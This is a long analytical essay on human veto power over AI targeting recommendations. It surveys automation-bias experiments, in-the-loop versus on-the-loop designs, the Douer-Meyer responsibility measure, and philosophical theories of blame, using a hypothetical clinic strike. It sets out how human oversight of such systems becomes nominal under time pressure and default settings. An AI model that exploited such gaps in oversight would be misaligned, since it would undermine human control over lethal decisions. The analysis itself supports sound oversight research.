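*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy. Making the robot more humanlike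 had at most a modest effect.

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reported strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and reported that explanations reduced it. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments on it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Bruce Schneier reproduced the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

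The University of Haifa's page for a project by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross describes an experimental survey in which military personnel assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) discusses what appears to be the same study and writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. He found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

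This result is valuable because the participants belonged to a military that reportedly uses such systems in war, but it measures something narrower than the word "aversion" suggests. The reported comparison is between two sources of information, not between right and wrong recommendations. If personnel approved 80 per cent of strikes proposed by analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by software, while only half of the strikes in each group were lawful, they would trust the software less than the analysts but still trust both too much. The lower approval rate would be harmful aversion only if the software were at least as reliable as the analysts.

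The effect of explanations is similarly ambiguous. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between AI and human sources, but the abstract reports only that it reduced aversion. The abstract also reports that explanations led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, wrote that the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each proposed strike. If people approve more strikes after seeing the sources, they may have understood the good recommendations better, or the added detail may have made every recommendation look more convincing.

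Other research suggests that explanations can either help people catch an AI's errors or make them trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite work showing that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that listed "military records" as a source would probably have reassured the officer reviewing the clinic, but showing the date of the record might have saved the people inside.

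### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline crews | Yes, against other instruments | 75% followed a wrong automated checklist, 25% made the same error with paper |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | In the easier rounds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice, right or wrong |
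| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, in the rounds used to measure errors | Adjusted probability of following wrong advice 8.3% and 18.2% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | No, only from memory | Most reversed their answer when random advice contradicted it |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More so when the system showed explanations | Less willing to approve strikes on AI advice than on human advice |

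The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they addressed different questions. People can accept too much wrong advice from a machine and still prefer advice from a person. The source of the advice may also matter little, since the cadets switched at almost the same rate for AI and human advisers.

The most important real difference is probably whether participants could see that the advice was wrong. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study saw each image only briefly and had to rely on memory when the robot disagreed, while cadets in the easier rounds still had visible features to rely on. Horowitz and Kahn also found more switching in their harder rounds, which fits this explanation. But participants in those rounds had less time and saw less of the aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of missing evidence.

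The airline crews are a partial exception, since they had other instruments available and most of those with the automated checklist still shut down the wrong engine. Available evidence doesn't help much if the procedure doesn't prompt people to consult it. In the aircraft experiments, by contrast, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which gave them a judgement to compare with the AI's and perhaps to defend. A reviewing officer usually sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent view. The cadets' low error rate may well therefore understate the error rate in real reviews.

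Higher stakes are supposed to make people warier of algorithms, and the Israeli results support this. Holbrook and colleagues' results do not, even though participants saw pictures of drone-strike victims meant to make them take the task seriously. The two findings may be compatible. If caution means relying on one's own judgement, it requires some confidence in that judgement, and a person who barely remembers the target has very little. The Israeli personnel also had an obvious safe option. They could refuse a strike because of its high expected toll, without knowing whether the system had identified the target correctly.

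Training and character may account for some of the rest. Holbrook's participants were not soldiers, while the Israeli personnel and the cadets had military training. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* says that trust varied with individual predispositions, and the comment below Schneier's post adds that vengefulness towards the adversary raised approval rates. If that is right, whether a reviewer approves a recommendation may depend partly on her feelings about the enemy, however good the software's explanations are.

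Reports that officers approved each of Lavender's targets in Gaza in 20 seconds, which the Israeli military disputes, are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the Israeli experiments. If the reports are right, the difference may arise partly because survey participants choose how much civilian harm to accept, while officers in a war work within limits set by their commanders. The NZ Herald reported a large change in those limits. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level target, while the rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, said it accepted about 15 for one low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. An officer who would hesitate over 15 deaths in a survey may approve them when the rules permit it.

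The same report describes software that used drone footage and mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians a raid might harm. Expected civilian harm made participants in the experiment most cautious about the AI. If a real system also produces that estimate, and the estimate is too low, it will make the personnel who are most wary of the AI less cautious.

An experiment on individual judgement won't detect mistakes that personnel make by following procedures that call for too much trust in an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues propose studying such mistakes with teams in a laboratory.

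### What no experiment has measured

None of these experiments reproduces the reviewing officer's working day. The cadets saw ten aircraft and took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. At forty recommendations an hour, the officer sees 320 in an eight-hour shift and has to stay equally careful throughout.

The advice in the aircraft experiments and in Holbrook's was wrong about half the time. Researchers have good reason to do this, because a study with one error in a thousand would need an enormous number of trials. But such frequent errors rule out long runs of correct advice, which is when Lyell and Coiera's review suggests people miss the most errors. After the practice rounds, participants in the aircraft experiments were not told whether each answer had been right, so they had no track record on which to base trust or suspicion.

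The experiments also lack real consequences, for ethical reasons that are unlikely to change. Participants could not kill anyone by approving a strike or endanger fellow soldiers by rejecting one. They also had no commander who had ordered them to keep pace or who would ask why they had rejected ten strikes in a row. Such pressure could make people approve advice they privately doubt, and an experiment would record this as trust unless participants were also asked what they believed.

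Slower changes are even harder to test. An Australian Army Research Centre article on decision support and ethical choices describes the worry that soldiers will have less incentive to stop things going wrong if they can blame a system. It also mentions what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. A survey of a few minutes that compares how people decide with and without a machine's advice can't show whether an officer who has accepted such advice for three years could still do the job without it.

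Errors of omission have had less attention in this military research than errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them, because their participants could correct an answer only after the system had given advice. All the targeting experiments put the person in the loop, so none tested whether people on the loop would notice a wrong attack in time to stop it.

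## How much control does a veto give, in the loop and on the loop?

The control a veto gives depends partly on the judgement of the person who holds it, but also on what happens if she does nothing, how long she has to decide, and whether she has information about the target that the system lacks. The same careful reviewer can therefore have a lot of control in one design and almost none in another.

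### If the person does nothing

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. To be in control, a person must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. She also needs enough capacity, including reaction time, to cope with any obstacles.

This account of control in general also applies well to a veto. Suppose the reviewing officer wants to let lawful strikes through and stop unlawful ones. If she is distracted, she doesn't sense the problem. If she is unsure, she senses it but can't decide. If she is overloaded, she could handle any one recommendation but not all of them in time. If her radio link fails, she may know what to do but be unable to do it. In each case, the default determines what happens.

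| The person is | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted | The recommendation waits | The strike goes ahead unseen |
| Unsure | She can withhold approval while she checks | The strike goes ahead unless she aborts in time |
| Overloaded | A queue builds up | Strikes go ahead without review |
| Cut off | No strike | The strike goes ahead, unless the system stops when the link fails |

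Which default is safer depends on whether a wrongful attack or a failure to fire would do more harm. The in-the-loop column is better in every row for the people in the clinic, but it may be worse in every row for sailors with a missile heading towards them, because their defence won't fire if a distracted operator doesn't approve it.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body, prefers an in-the-loop design except when there is almost no time to respond. It calls this design "management by consent", as opposed to "management by exception", in which the person reacts only when something seems wrong. Having to approve keeps the operator engaged, which should reduce automation bias.

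Consent keeps people engaged only if giving it takes some thought. The in-the-loop default can also weaken without anyone changing the software. An unsure reviewer has an incentive to approve if a rejection requires a written reason and an approval does not. She has another if her commander treats every waiting recommendation as a delay she must explain. The system still does nothing without her, but approving has become her easiest option. Training may not be enough to counter this. Kahn and colleagues concluded from a case study in aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

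On the loop, the difficulty is staying alert. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a supervisor must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it. The US Army met this problem with its Patriot missile system. After the shootdowns of 2003, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's internal effort to improve operators' vigilance (Hawley 2017).

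### How long each recommendation gets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day without a break, for a total of 240 hours. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, one reviewer can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If it makes 10,000, one reviewer can spend 86 seconds on each, slightly less than the officer in the clinic case had.

These are generous estimates of review time. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review every recommendation, and all three are counted among the 20 reviewers, each person has 4.8 minutes per recommendation at the lower volume and 29 seconds at the higher one. The headquarters would need 200 reviewers to restore 14.4 minutes at the higher volume, which would cancel much of the staff savings that make the software attractive.

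Reviewers can divide their time unequally. At 10,000 recommendations, they could spend 30 seconds on each of 9,000 and still have almost ten minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. This makes sense if a 30-second look shows which cases need longer. Reviewers might not have picked out the clinic that way, because an outdated record can look just like a current one unless the screen shows its date.

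Now suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations and the reviewers insist on 14.4 minutes for each, so they finish only 1,000. The other 9,000 strikes do not happen if the reviewers are in the loop, but go ahead without review if they are on the loop. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, those 9,000 include 90 wrongful strikes, which go ahead on the loop, and 8,910 sound ones, which the force gives up in the loop. A commander under pressure to attack will notice the loss of sound strikes at once, and may tell the reviewers to work faster.

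Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by the research analyst Khyati Singh, proposes a "Time Test" for whether a veto gives real control. She argues that a person who has to veto a machine's decision within seconds no longer exercises true control and becomes "a mere procedural cog". She wants legal reviews to set realistic time standards, but gives no figures. A single figure would be hard to defend, since a tank in an open desert may take a few seconds to verify and a building in a city may take hours. Comparing the time claimed with the time available can still show that a claim of careful review is impossible. For example, if a headquarters says that 20 people working 12-hour shifts spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations in a day, the reviews would have taken about seven times the hours those people worked.

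### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that "in" and "on" the loop describe different kinds of causal role rather than different amounts of involvement. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. A person on the loop has a corrective role, because the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

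An older scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, hides this difference. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind. They use "veto" only for level 6, though a person at level 5 can also stop a strike by refusing approval.

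Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on what the system would do in her absence, even if her title suggests otherwise. Suppose that a supervisor watches an automated weapon and must press a key every minute to show that she is awake, and that the weapon stops if she doesn't. Her title may say that she is on the loop, but the weapon can't keep operating without her, so in that respect she is in the loop. By contrast, if an officer's staff have set the software to approve everything in her name, every strike would go ahead without her, even though her name appears on it.

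Baum and Laux also discuss a person who watches, sees nothing wrong and does not intervene. If the strike needs her sign-off, she is in the loop, however routine the sign-off is. If it doesn't, they hold that her restraint makes no causal difference to that strike, although it still matters that she would have stopped a defective one. This is true compared with her being absent, since the strike would have gone ahead anyway. But she could have aborted the strike, and compared with that, her restraint decided whether it happened. Both comparisons are accurate in the version of the clinic case where the officer hesitates too long, and the causal analysis doesn't determine which should count when people ask whether she is to blame.

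Neither role guarantees good supervision. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves every recommendation without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. A well-prepared supervisor on the loop may provide better oversight if she has time to act, so moving people into the loop does not always increase control.

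Baum and Laux call a corrective role synchronous if the person can stop the decision at hand, asynchronous if she reviews past decisions and changes how the system behaves in future, and anticipatory if she sets limits before the system runs. A weekly audit would come too late to save this clinic, but it might find the outdated record and save the next one. A rule against striking any building whose record is more than a year old might save this clinic, even if nobody looked at the building that afternoon.

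Some military writers want to move human control in this direction. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a tension between using AI to decide faster than an enemy and keeping direct human control, which gives up that speed. It proposes that people command the mission instead of controlling its execution, which would be left to the lowest possible level. That may preserve a good deal of control over the campaign as a whole, but nobody could veto a strike on a particular building, so nobody would stop a mistake that the commander did not foresee.

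Baum and Laux distinguish how a person forms her judgement from her causal role. In "complementary" use, she could in principle reach the same judgement independently, like a radiologist who examines the scan herself as well as the software's marks on it. In "hybrid" use she could not, because the software supplies part of what she perceives. Their example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. An officer with the original images and her own knowledge of the district is closer to the radiologist. An officer who sees only a finished target profile, as in Villar's objection, is closer to the surgeon, even if she is a gate for every strike.

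### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on this. They wanted to measure a person's causal responsibility, which they defined as her unique share in determining what the combined system of human and machine does. For a system that classifies objects and leaves the final action to a person, their measure is

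Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's classification of an object as a target or not, and Z is the final action, to engage the object or not. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that always happens has an entropy of 0, and one that happens nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed.

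H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the force will engage an object, for an observer who knows only how often it engages objects in general. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer learns how the system classified the object. If the observer can predict the final action with certainty from the classification, no uncertainty remains and the person scores 0. If the classification doesn't help predict the action, all the uncertainty remains and the person scores 1. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person because their model contains no other source of variation.

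Suppose that a system examines 1,000 objects and flags 200 as targets, and that the force engages only flagged objects. A reviewer vetoes 5 per cent of the flagged objects, so the force engages 190. Someone who knows the classifications can be certain that the force will not engage the 800 unflagged objects. Each flagged object still has a 5 per cent chance of a veto, which has an entropy of 0.286 bits. Flagged objects are a fifth of the total, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.057 bits per object. Without the classifications, each object has a 19 per cent chance of being engaged, which has an entropy of 0.701 bits. Knowing the classifications therefore leaves about 8 per cent of the original uncertainty (0.057 / 0.701).

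| Flagged objects vetoed | Objects engaged | Uncertainty before the classification (bits) | Uncertainty after it (bits) | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 190 | 0.701 | 0.057 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.469 | 0.200 | 43% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 71% |

Vetoing 95 per cent leaves as much uncertainty after the classification as vetoing 5 per cent, but it gives a much higher score because engagement is so rare that there is little uncertainty before the classification. A reviewer who vetoes everything has no score, because both entropies are then 0.

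### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of an autonomous weapon system that requires some human involvement before it engages. The weapon and the person each try to tell targets from objects that resemble them. Douer and Meyer describe how well each can do this by its "detection sensitivity", the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means classifying about 69 per cent of objects correctly, and a sensitivity of 2.3 means about 87 per cent.

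In the model, the person is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the weapon is. She has a separate source of information and the same view of how bad each mistake would be. The more the weapon's sensitivity exceeds hers, the more often she should follow it, and the less she contributes. Her responsibility score is below 20 per cent when the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and close to 0 when it is more than three times hers. When the weapon's sensitivity is less than a third of hers, she is almost fully responsible for the result.

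If the operator and the system are equally good, her share is between 40 and 60 per cent when both are accurate, because her own judgement and the system's advice are both worth using. It is between 60 and 80 per cent when both are poor, because weak advice gives her little reason to change her mind.

Her share also rises if she disagrees with the designers about the costs of mistakes. If the weapon discriminates three times as well as she does, but their thresholds for calling something a target differ by a factor of more than ten, her share rises from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50. An officer who thinks that killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will rightly overrule the weapon more often, even though it is better at recognising targets. Douer and Meyer present this result as counterintuitive, but such disagreement is a good reason to have a person there.

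They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because someone with a major formal role may contribute very little. They also warn that organisations may include people only to satisfy regulations. The conclusion holds where the person has less information than the system and the same objectives. It is weaker for mistakes like the one involving the clinic. The system may analyse most images far better than the officer, but she can still judge a particular building better if she has driven past it.

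### Why the default disappears, and how time restores it

In this model a person has the same score in the loop and on the loop, even though the two designs have opposite defaults. This is because the model assumes that the person always reaches a decision and always carries it out. Her choice depends on the same information in both designs, and only the way she carries it out differs, so the force engages the same objects and the entropies are equal. Douer and Meyer say that the result holds for some configurations when one neglects time.

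With a time limit, the two designs give different results. Suppose the reviewer who would veto 5 per cent of the 200 flagged objects has time to review only half of them, chosen without regard to what the system found. She vetoes 5 and does not object to the other 95. In the loop, the force engages only those 95, because it cannot engage the 100 objects she never reached. On the loop, it engages those 100 as well, or 195 in total. Her score is about 44 per cent in the loop and 5 per cent on the loop, compared with 8 per cent in either design when she had time to review everything.

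Most of her 44 per cent score comes from recommendations that expired while she was busy with others, so it does not mean that she has become more careful or more powerful. If an enemy had jammed her radio for half the day, the formula would give the same result and attribute the effects of the jamming to her. Douer and Meyer leave decision time, and the limits on how much information a person can process, for later work.

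Defaults can matter even without a deadline, because doing nothing is easier than acting. Suppose the officer sees almost no difference between the two options for a building. The model's rational person would still pick the slightly better option, but a tired officer may do nothing and leave the outcome to the default.

### Influence is not judgement

The measure captures how far the final actions depart from what the system's classifications would predict, but not whether the departures were wise. A reviewer who tosses a coin for each of the 200 flagged objects and vetoes half of them scores 43 per cent. So does one who finds the 100 that are civilian buildings and vetoes only those. An officer who studies all 200, correctly concludes that every one is a lawful target and approves them all scores 0, as does one who approves them without looking.

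The score also does not measure how important a veto was. If the officer stops one strike out of 200, her score is about 1 per cent, even if that strike would have hit the clinic. When a system is usually right, a person who uses her veto well should seldom need it, so her score will be low. A low score therefore does not show that an army could safely remove her.

A simple rule in the program could make some vetoes that look like human judgement. Suppose the system gives each flagged object a confidence level, and the officer rejects the half with the lowest levels. She scores 43 per cent if the observer knows only which objects the system flagged. She scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's general formula, which takes account of all the information the system gathered and produced, because anyone who knew the confidence levels could predict all her decisions.

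The measure also gives a different answer from Baum and Laux's test. An officer in the loop who approves everything is necessary for every strike, because none would happen without her, but she scores 0 on the measure because her approval never varies. Both answers are correct, since she could stop each strike but has had no influence on which recommended strikes take place.

An earlier measure of causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer describe but reject for their purpose, is closer to this idea of necessity. It is calculated for a single event by counting how many things would have to change before a person's action became decisive. If the number is N, that person's responsibility is 1/(N+1). Suppose a strike needs approval from an analyst, a lawyer and a commander. If all three approve, each has a responsibility of 1 for the strike, because any of them could have stopped it alone.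 If all three refuse, each has a responsibility of only 1/3 for preventing it, because the other two would have had to approve before that person's refusal mattered. Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and requires a known set of actions, so a designer can't use it to predict a person's average contribution.

### What happened in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw a rectangle, judged from its height whether it stood for an intact or a defective item, and accepted or rejected it. A red or green light showed a classification system's output. Half the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one, and everyone worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

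The students' influence mostly matched the model's predictions. Students relied less on the weaker system, and those with the easy task relied less on either system. The main exception was students with the hard task and the accurate system, the combination that most resembles a person reviewing a much better machine. Their share should have been 12 per cent, but it was 46 per cent. They would have done better by simply following the system's light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability.

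More human influence therefore made the results worse. This is the opposite of automation bias, though the experiment's design may have encouraged it. Four in ten items were defective, the students learned after each trial whether they had been right, and they faced no social penalty for overruling the system.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a person using each system "remains responsible for the classification process". Agreement averaged 5.9 for the less accurate system. For the more accurate one, it averaged 5.0 among students given the easy task and 4.3 among those given the hard one. On average, they considered people less responsible when the system was more accurate, but still somewhat responsible. Sorting rectangles is very different from approving strikes, and the question did not separate causal responsibility from blame.

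### Looking back at one decision

An inquiry into the clinic would examine one approval, but entropy depends on how often things happen, so it can't describe a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore adapted their approach to past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. If a person has used a system many times, an investigator can still calculate that person's average share of responsibility from the records. For a single event in which the person chose the action, Douer and Meyer offer two other measures.

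The first is an information measure. It compares three estimates of the probability that an object is a target: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's observations alone, and one that combines both correctly. The person contributed little if the combined estimate is close to the system's, and most of the information if it is close to her own. A score of 50 per cent means both contributed equally.

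The second measure is how good the chosen action was compared with the best one available, given what the person knew at the time and the value of each possible outcome. The best action scores 1, and one that looked much worse scores close to 0.

In the paper's example, one object in five is the kind the system is looking for. The system flags an object, and the flag alone would make the probability that the object is of that kind 72 per cent. The person's observation alone would make it 1 per cent, and combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. The person rejects the flag, but the system was right. Her share of the information was 79 per cent, even though the system was generally more accurate than she was. Rejecting the flag still scores 1 for reasonableness, because someone with that evidence should reject it and will be wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

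Separating the quality of a decision from its result is a real advance. An officer would not score badly merely because civilians died, or well because a reckless approval happened to hit a command post. But the measure requires numbers that are difficult to justify, and the score depends on how bad the investigator thinks it is to bomb a clinic. Suppose that the clinic officer had no information of her own, that the system was right nine times in ten, and that destroying a command post has a value of 10 and leaving a building alone a value of 0. If hitting a clinic has a value of minus 50, the expected value of approving is 4, and approval scores 1. If it has a value of minus 200, the expected value is minus 11, and approval scores almost 0.

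The score can even depend on the units used to measure value. The formula uses exponentials, so an action 1 point worse than the best scores 37 per cent. If the investigator divides all the values by ten, the gap becomes 0.1 and the same action scores 90 per cent, although the decision has not changed.

Another difficulty is that the measure takes the officer's information as given. If she could have opened the record and seen that it was out of date, but did not bother, it assesses her approval only on the little she knew. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that existing methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome. Their framework models the causal links between people and AI systems, and uses counterfactual reasoning to allow for what each could be expected to know. In the clinic case,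 an investigator would have to decide whether a reviewer with ninety seconds could reasonably be expected to open the record and read its date.

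## When is a person who does not veto a wrongful attack morally to blame?

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition, and says most philosophers think someone who meets both is responsible. A veto mainly affects control. It lets the reviewing officer reject the strike on the clinic, but she may still not know that the building is a clinic.

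### What the officer has to know

In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, John may need to be aware of what he is doing, why it is wrong, what could result, and what else he could do. If he thinks the button is a light switch, blaming him seems wrong unless the mistake is his own fault.

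The officer knows that she is approving a strike and that bombing a clinic would be wrong, but she doesn't know that this strike will hit one. Philosophers disagree about how specifically she must foresee the consequences to be blameworthy. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, think she must believe that an event of exactly this kind could result. Others think it is enough to believe that someone might come to harm. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, about three of the 320 recommendations she reviews in a shift are wrong. She can foresee that she will eventually approve a wrongful strike, but not which one. She has that general awareness whenever she approves a strike, including the lawful ones, so it can't be enough to make her blameworthy for this one.

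Neil Levy argues that a person is to blame only if she also believes she has an alternative. An officer who formally has a veto but thinks that only a colonel may reject a target does not meet this condition. Carolina Sartorio disagrees in cases where the person's belief that she has no alternative plays no part in her deliberation. On Sartorio's view, an officer who wrongly thinks she has no choice, but approves the attack because she wants the building destroyed, may still deserve blame.

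A person can be to blame for not vetoing a wrongful attack without strictly knowing the facts that make it wrong. In a case by Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman believes the powder is arsenic but has no good reason to, so he doesn't know that it is, yet he is as blameworthy as if he did. Similarly, an officer who believes a rumour that the target building is a clinic, and approves the attack anyway, can't excuse herself by saying the rumour was poor evidence.

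### Could she have checked?

Suppose one click opens the record behind each recommendation, and reading its date takes ten seconds. Checking all forty would take less than seven minutes an hour, but the officer never does it. Holly Smith calls this kind of failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that her later conduct is wrong. Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant.

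Philosophers disagree about when an officer who approves a wrongful strike in ignorance is to blame. Zimmerman and Rosen argue that she is to blame for approving it only if she is to blame for her ignorance. She can't choose her beliefs at will, so any blame for her ignorance must come from something she did or failed to do, such as not opening the target's record. But she is to blame for that only if she knew it was wrong. If it never occurred to her that records go out of date, that ignorance must in turn be traced to an earlier failing, perhaps inattention at a briefing, and the same question arises again. On this view, she is to blame only if her ignorance traces back to an act she performed while consciously believing that, all things considered, she should not. Few careless people have done anything so deliberate, so the argument would excuse most careless reviewers.

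Most philosophers reject this conclusion, but for different reasons. Some say that if the officer would have agreed, when asked, that old records are unreliable, she was aware of it in the relevant sense even though she wasn't thinking about it. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable when it results from vices such as laziness or overconfidence and one could reasonably have expected the person to do better. Levy replies that an overconfident person who sees nothing wrong with her confidence has no reason, from her own point of view, to correct it.

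A third group bases blame on what a person's conduct reveals about her concern for others. On this view, an officer who would have opened the record if her brother had lived on that street did not care enough about the people who did live there. Most of this group also think a person must know the relevant facts to be blameworthy, so they would have trouble blaming an officer who cares about civilians but forgets to look.

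George Sher and others think a person can be to blame for a wrong she didn't know she was doing, even if no earlier fault of hers led to it. They ask whether she should and could have known, given her evidence, her abilities and her opportunity to use them. In Sher's example, a mother leaves her dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, gets caught up in a dispute at her children's school, and forgets the dog for hours. She loves the dog and did nothing wrong beforehand, but she still seems to be at fault.

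This last approach suits a reviewing post best, because the job is largely to notice things. It also explains why working conditions matter. Its defenders blame people for not using an ability only when nothing significant prevented them from using it, and a seventh hour of nearly identical recommendations may well count as significant. An officer who misses the date on her three-hundredth recommendation of the day has more excuse than one who misses it on her third.

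Suppose that the officer could not have checked, because the screen shows no date and finding it would take a twenty-minute phone call. None of these philosophers would blame her for her ignorance unless she had done something earlier to cause it. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, describe a comparable military case. A pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed it as a legitimate target, and an investigation finds that it was carrying refugees. They argue that legal liability in such teams should depend on the details of how the human and the machine interacted. Moral blame also depends on these details, such as whether the pilot could have looked at the convoy himself.

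However, the officer can still reject a target she cannot check. Alexander Guerrero argues that people should hold back when an action might cause serious harm and they are unsure whether it is permissible. If the officer applied this principle to every target she could not verify, she might have to reject 320 strikes a shift to prevent about three wrongful ones. That may be right, but it amounts to refusing the post. The principle is more useful when a particular target stands out, such as a building whose military use is known to change from week to week.

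### Doubts and pressure

Suppose instead that the officer notices that the record is nine years old and sees what might be ambulances outside. Her commander complained about rejections that morning, so she approves the attack. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse here. On Guerrero's view, she can be blameworthy for taking the risk even if her uncertainty was not her fault. Philip Robichaud would say that she can be blameworthy if she believed she had sufficient reason to refuse, even if she did not believe the reason was decisive.

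She may also have talked herself out of the doubt. The encyclopedia describes Susan, whose friends argue that she need not pay taxes. She finds their arguments weak but wants to fit in, so she concludes that they are right, while unconsciously still believing that she ought to pay. Ishtiyaque Haji uses such self-deception to argue that an unconscious belief can be enough for blame. In the same way, an officer could easily decide that the ambulances are delivery vans when everyone else in the room is approving targets.

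Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, considered when a threat excuses a person. He imagined several men called Jones, each of whom has decided to do something before someone threatens him with a terrible penalty for not doing it. One Jones is so stubborn that he ignores the threat, and his responsibility is unchanged. Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts out of terror alone, so he is not responsible for the action. A third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, because a threat excuses a person only if it is the reason he acted.

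By this test, an officer who was going to approve the strike anyway can't use her commander's complaint as an excuse. Even if the complaint moved her, it was not coercion in Frankfurt's sense, which involves threats so harsh that any reasonable person would submit. The prospect of a bad performance report makes refusal harder, which is a reason to blame her less and to blame the commander too. Frankfurt admits that it would be hard to know which motive led a man like the third Jones to act. An investigator would have the same trouble with the officer, and she might not know herself.

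### If a veto would have changed nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects the familiar excuse "I had no choice" with the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt attacks this principle with his best-known example. A man called Black wants a man called Jones to perform some action and watches him closely. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force him to change his mind, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

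The example is artificial, but something similar could happen at a headquarters. Suppose the officer's commander has decided to tell a colleague to approve the strike if she rejects it. She doesn't know this, and she approves it herself. Unlike Jones, she could have acted differently by rejecting the strike, but that would not have saved the clinic. Frankfurt's reasoning still applies, because the commander's plan had no influence on her and so doesn't excuse her.

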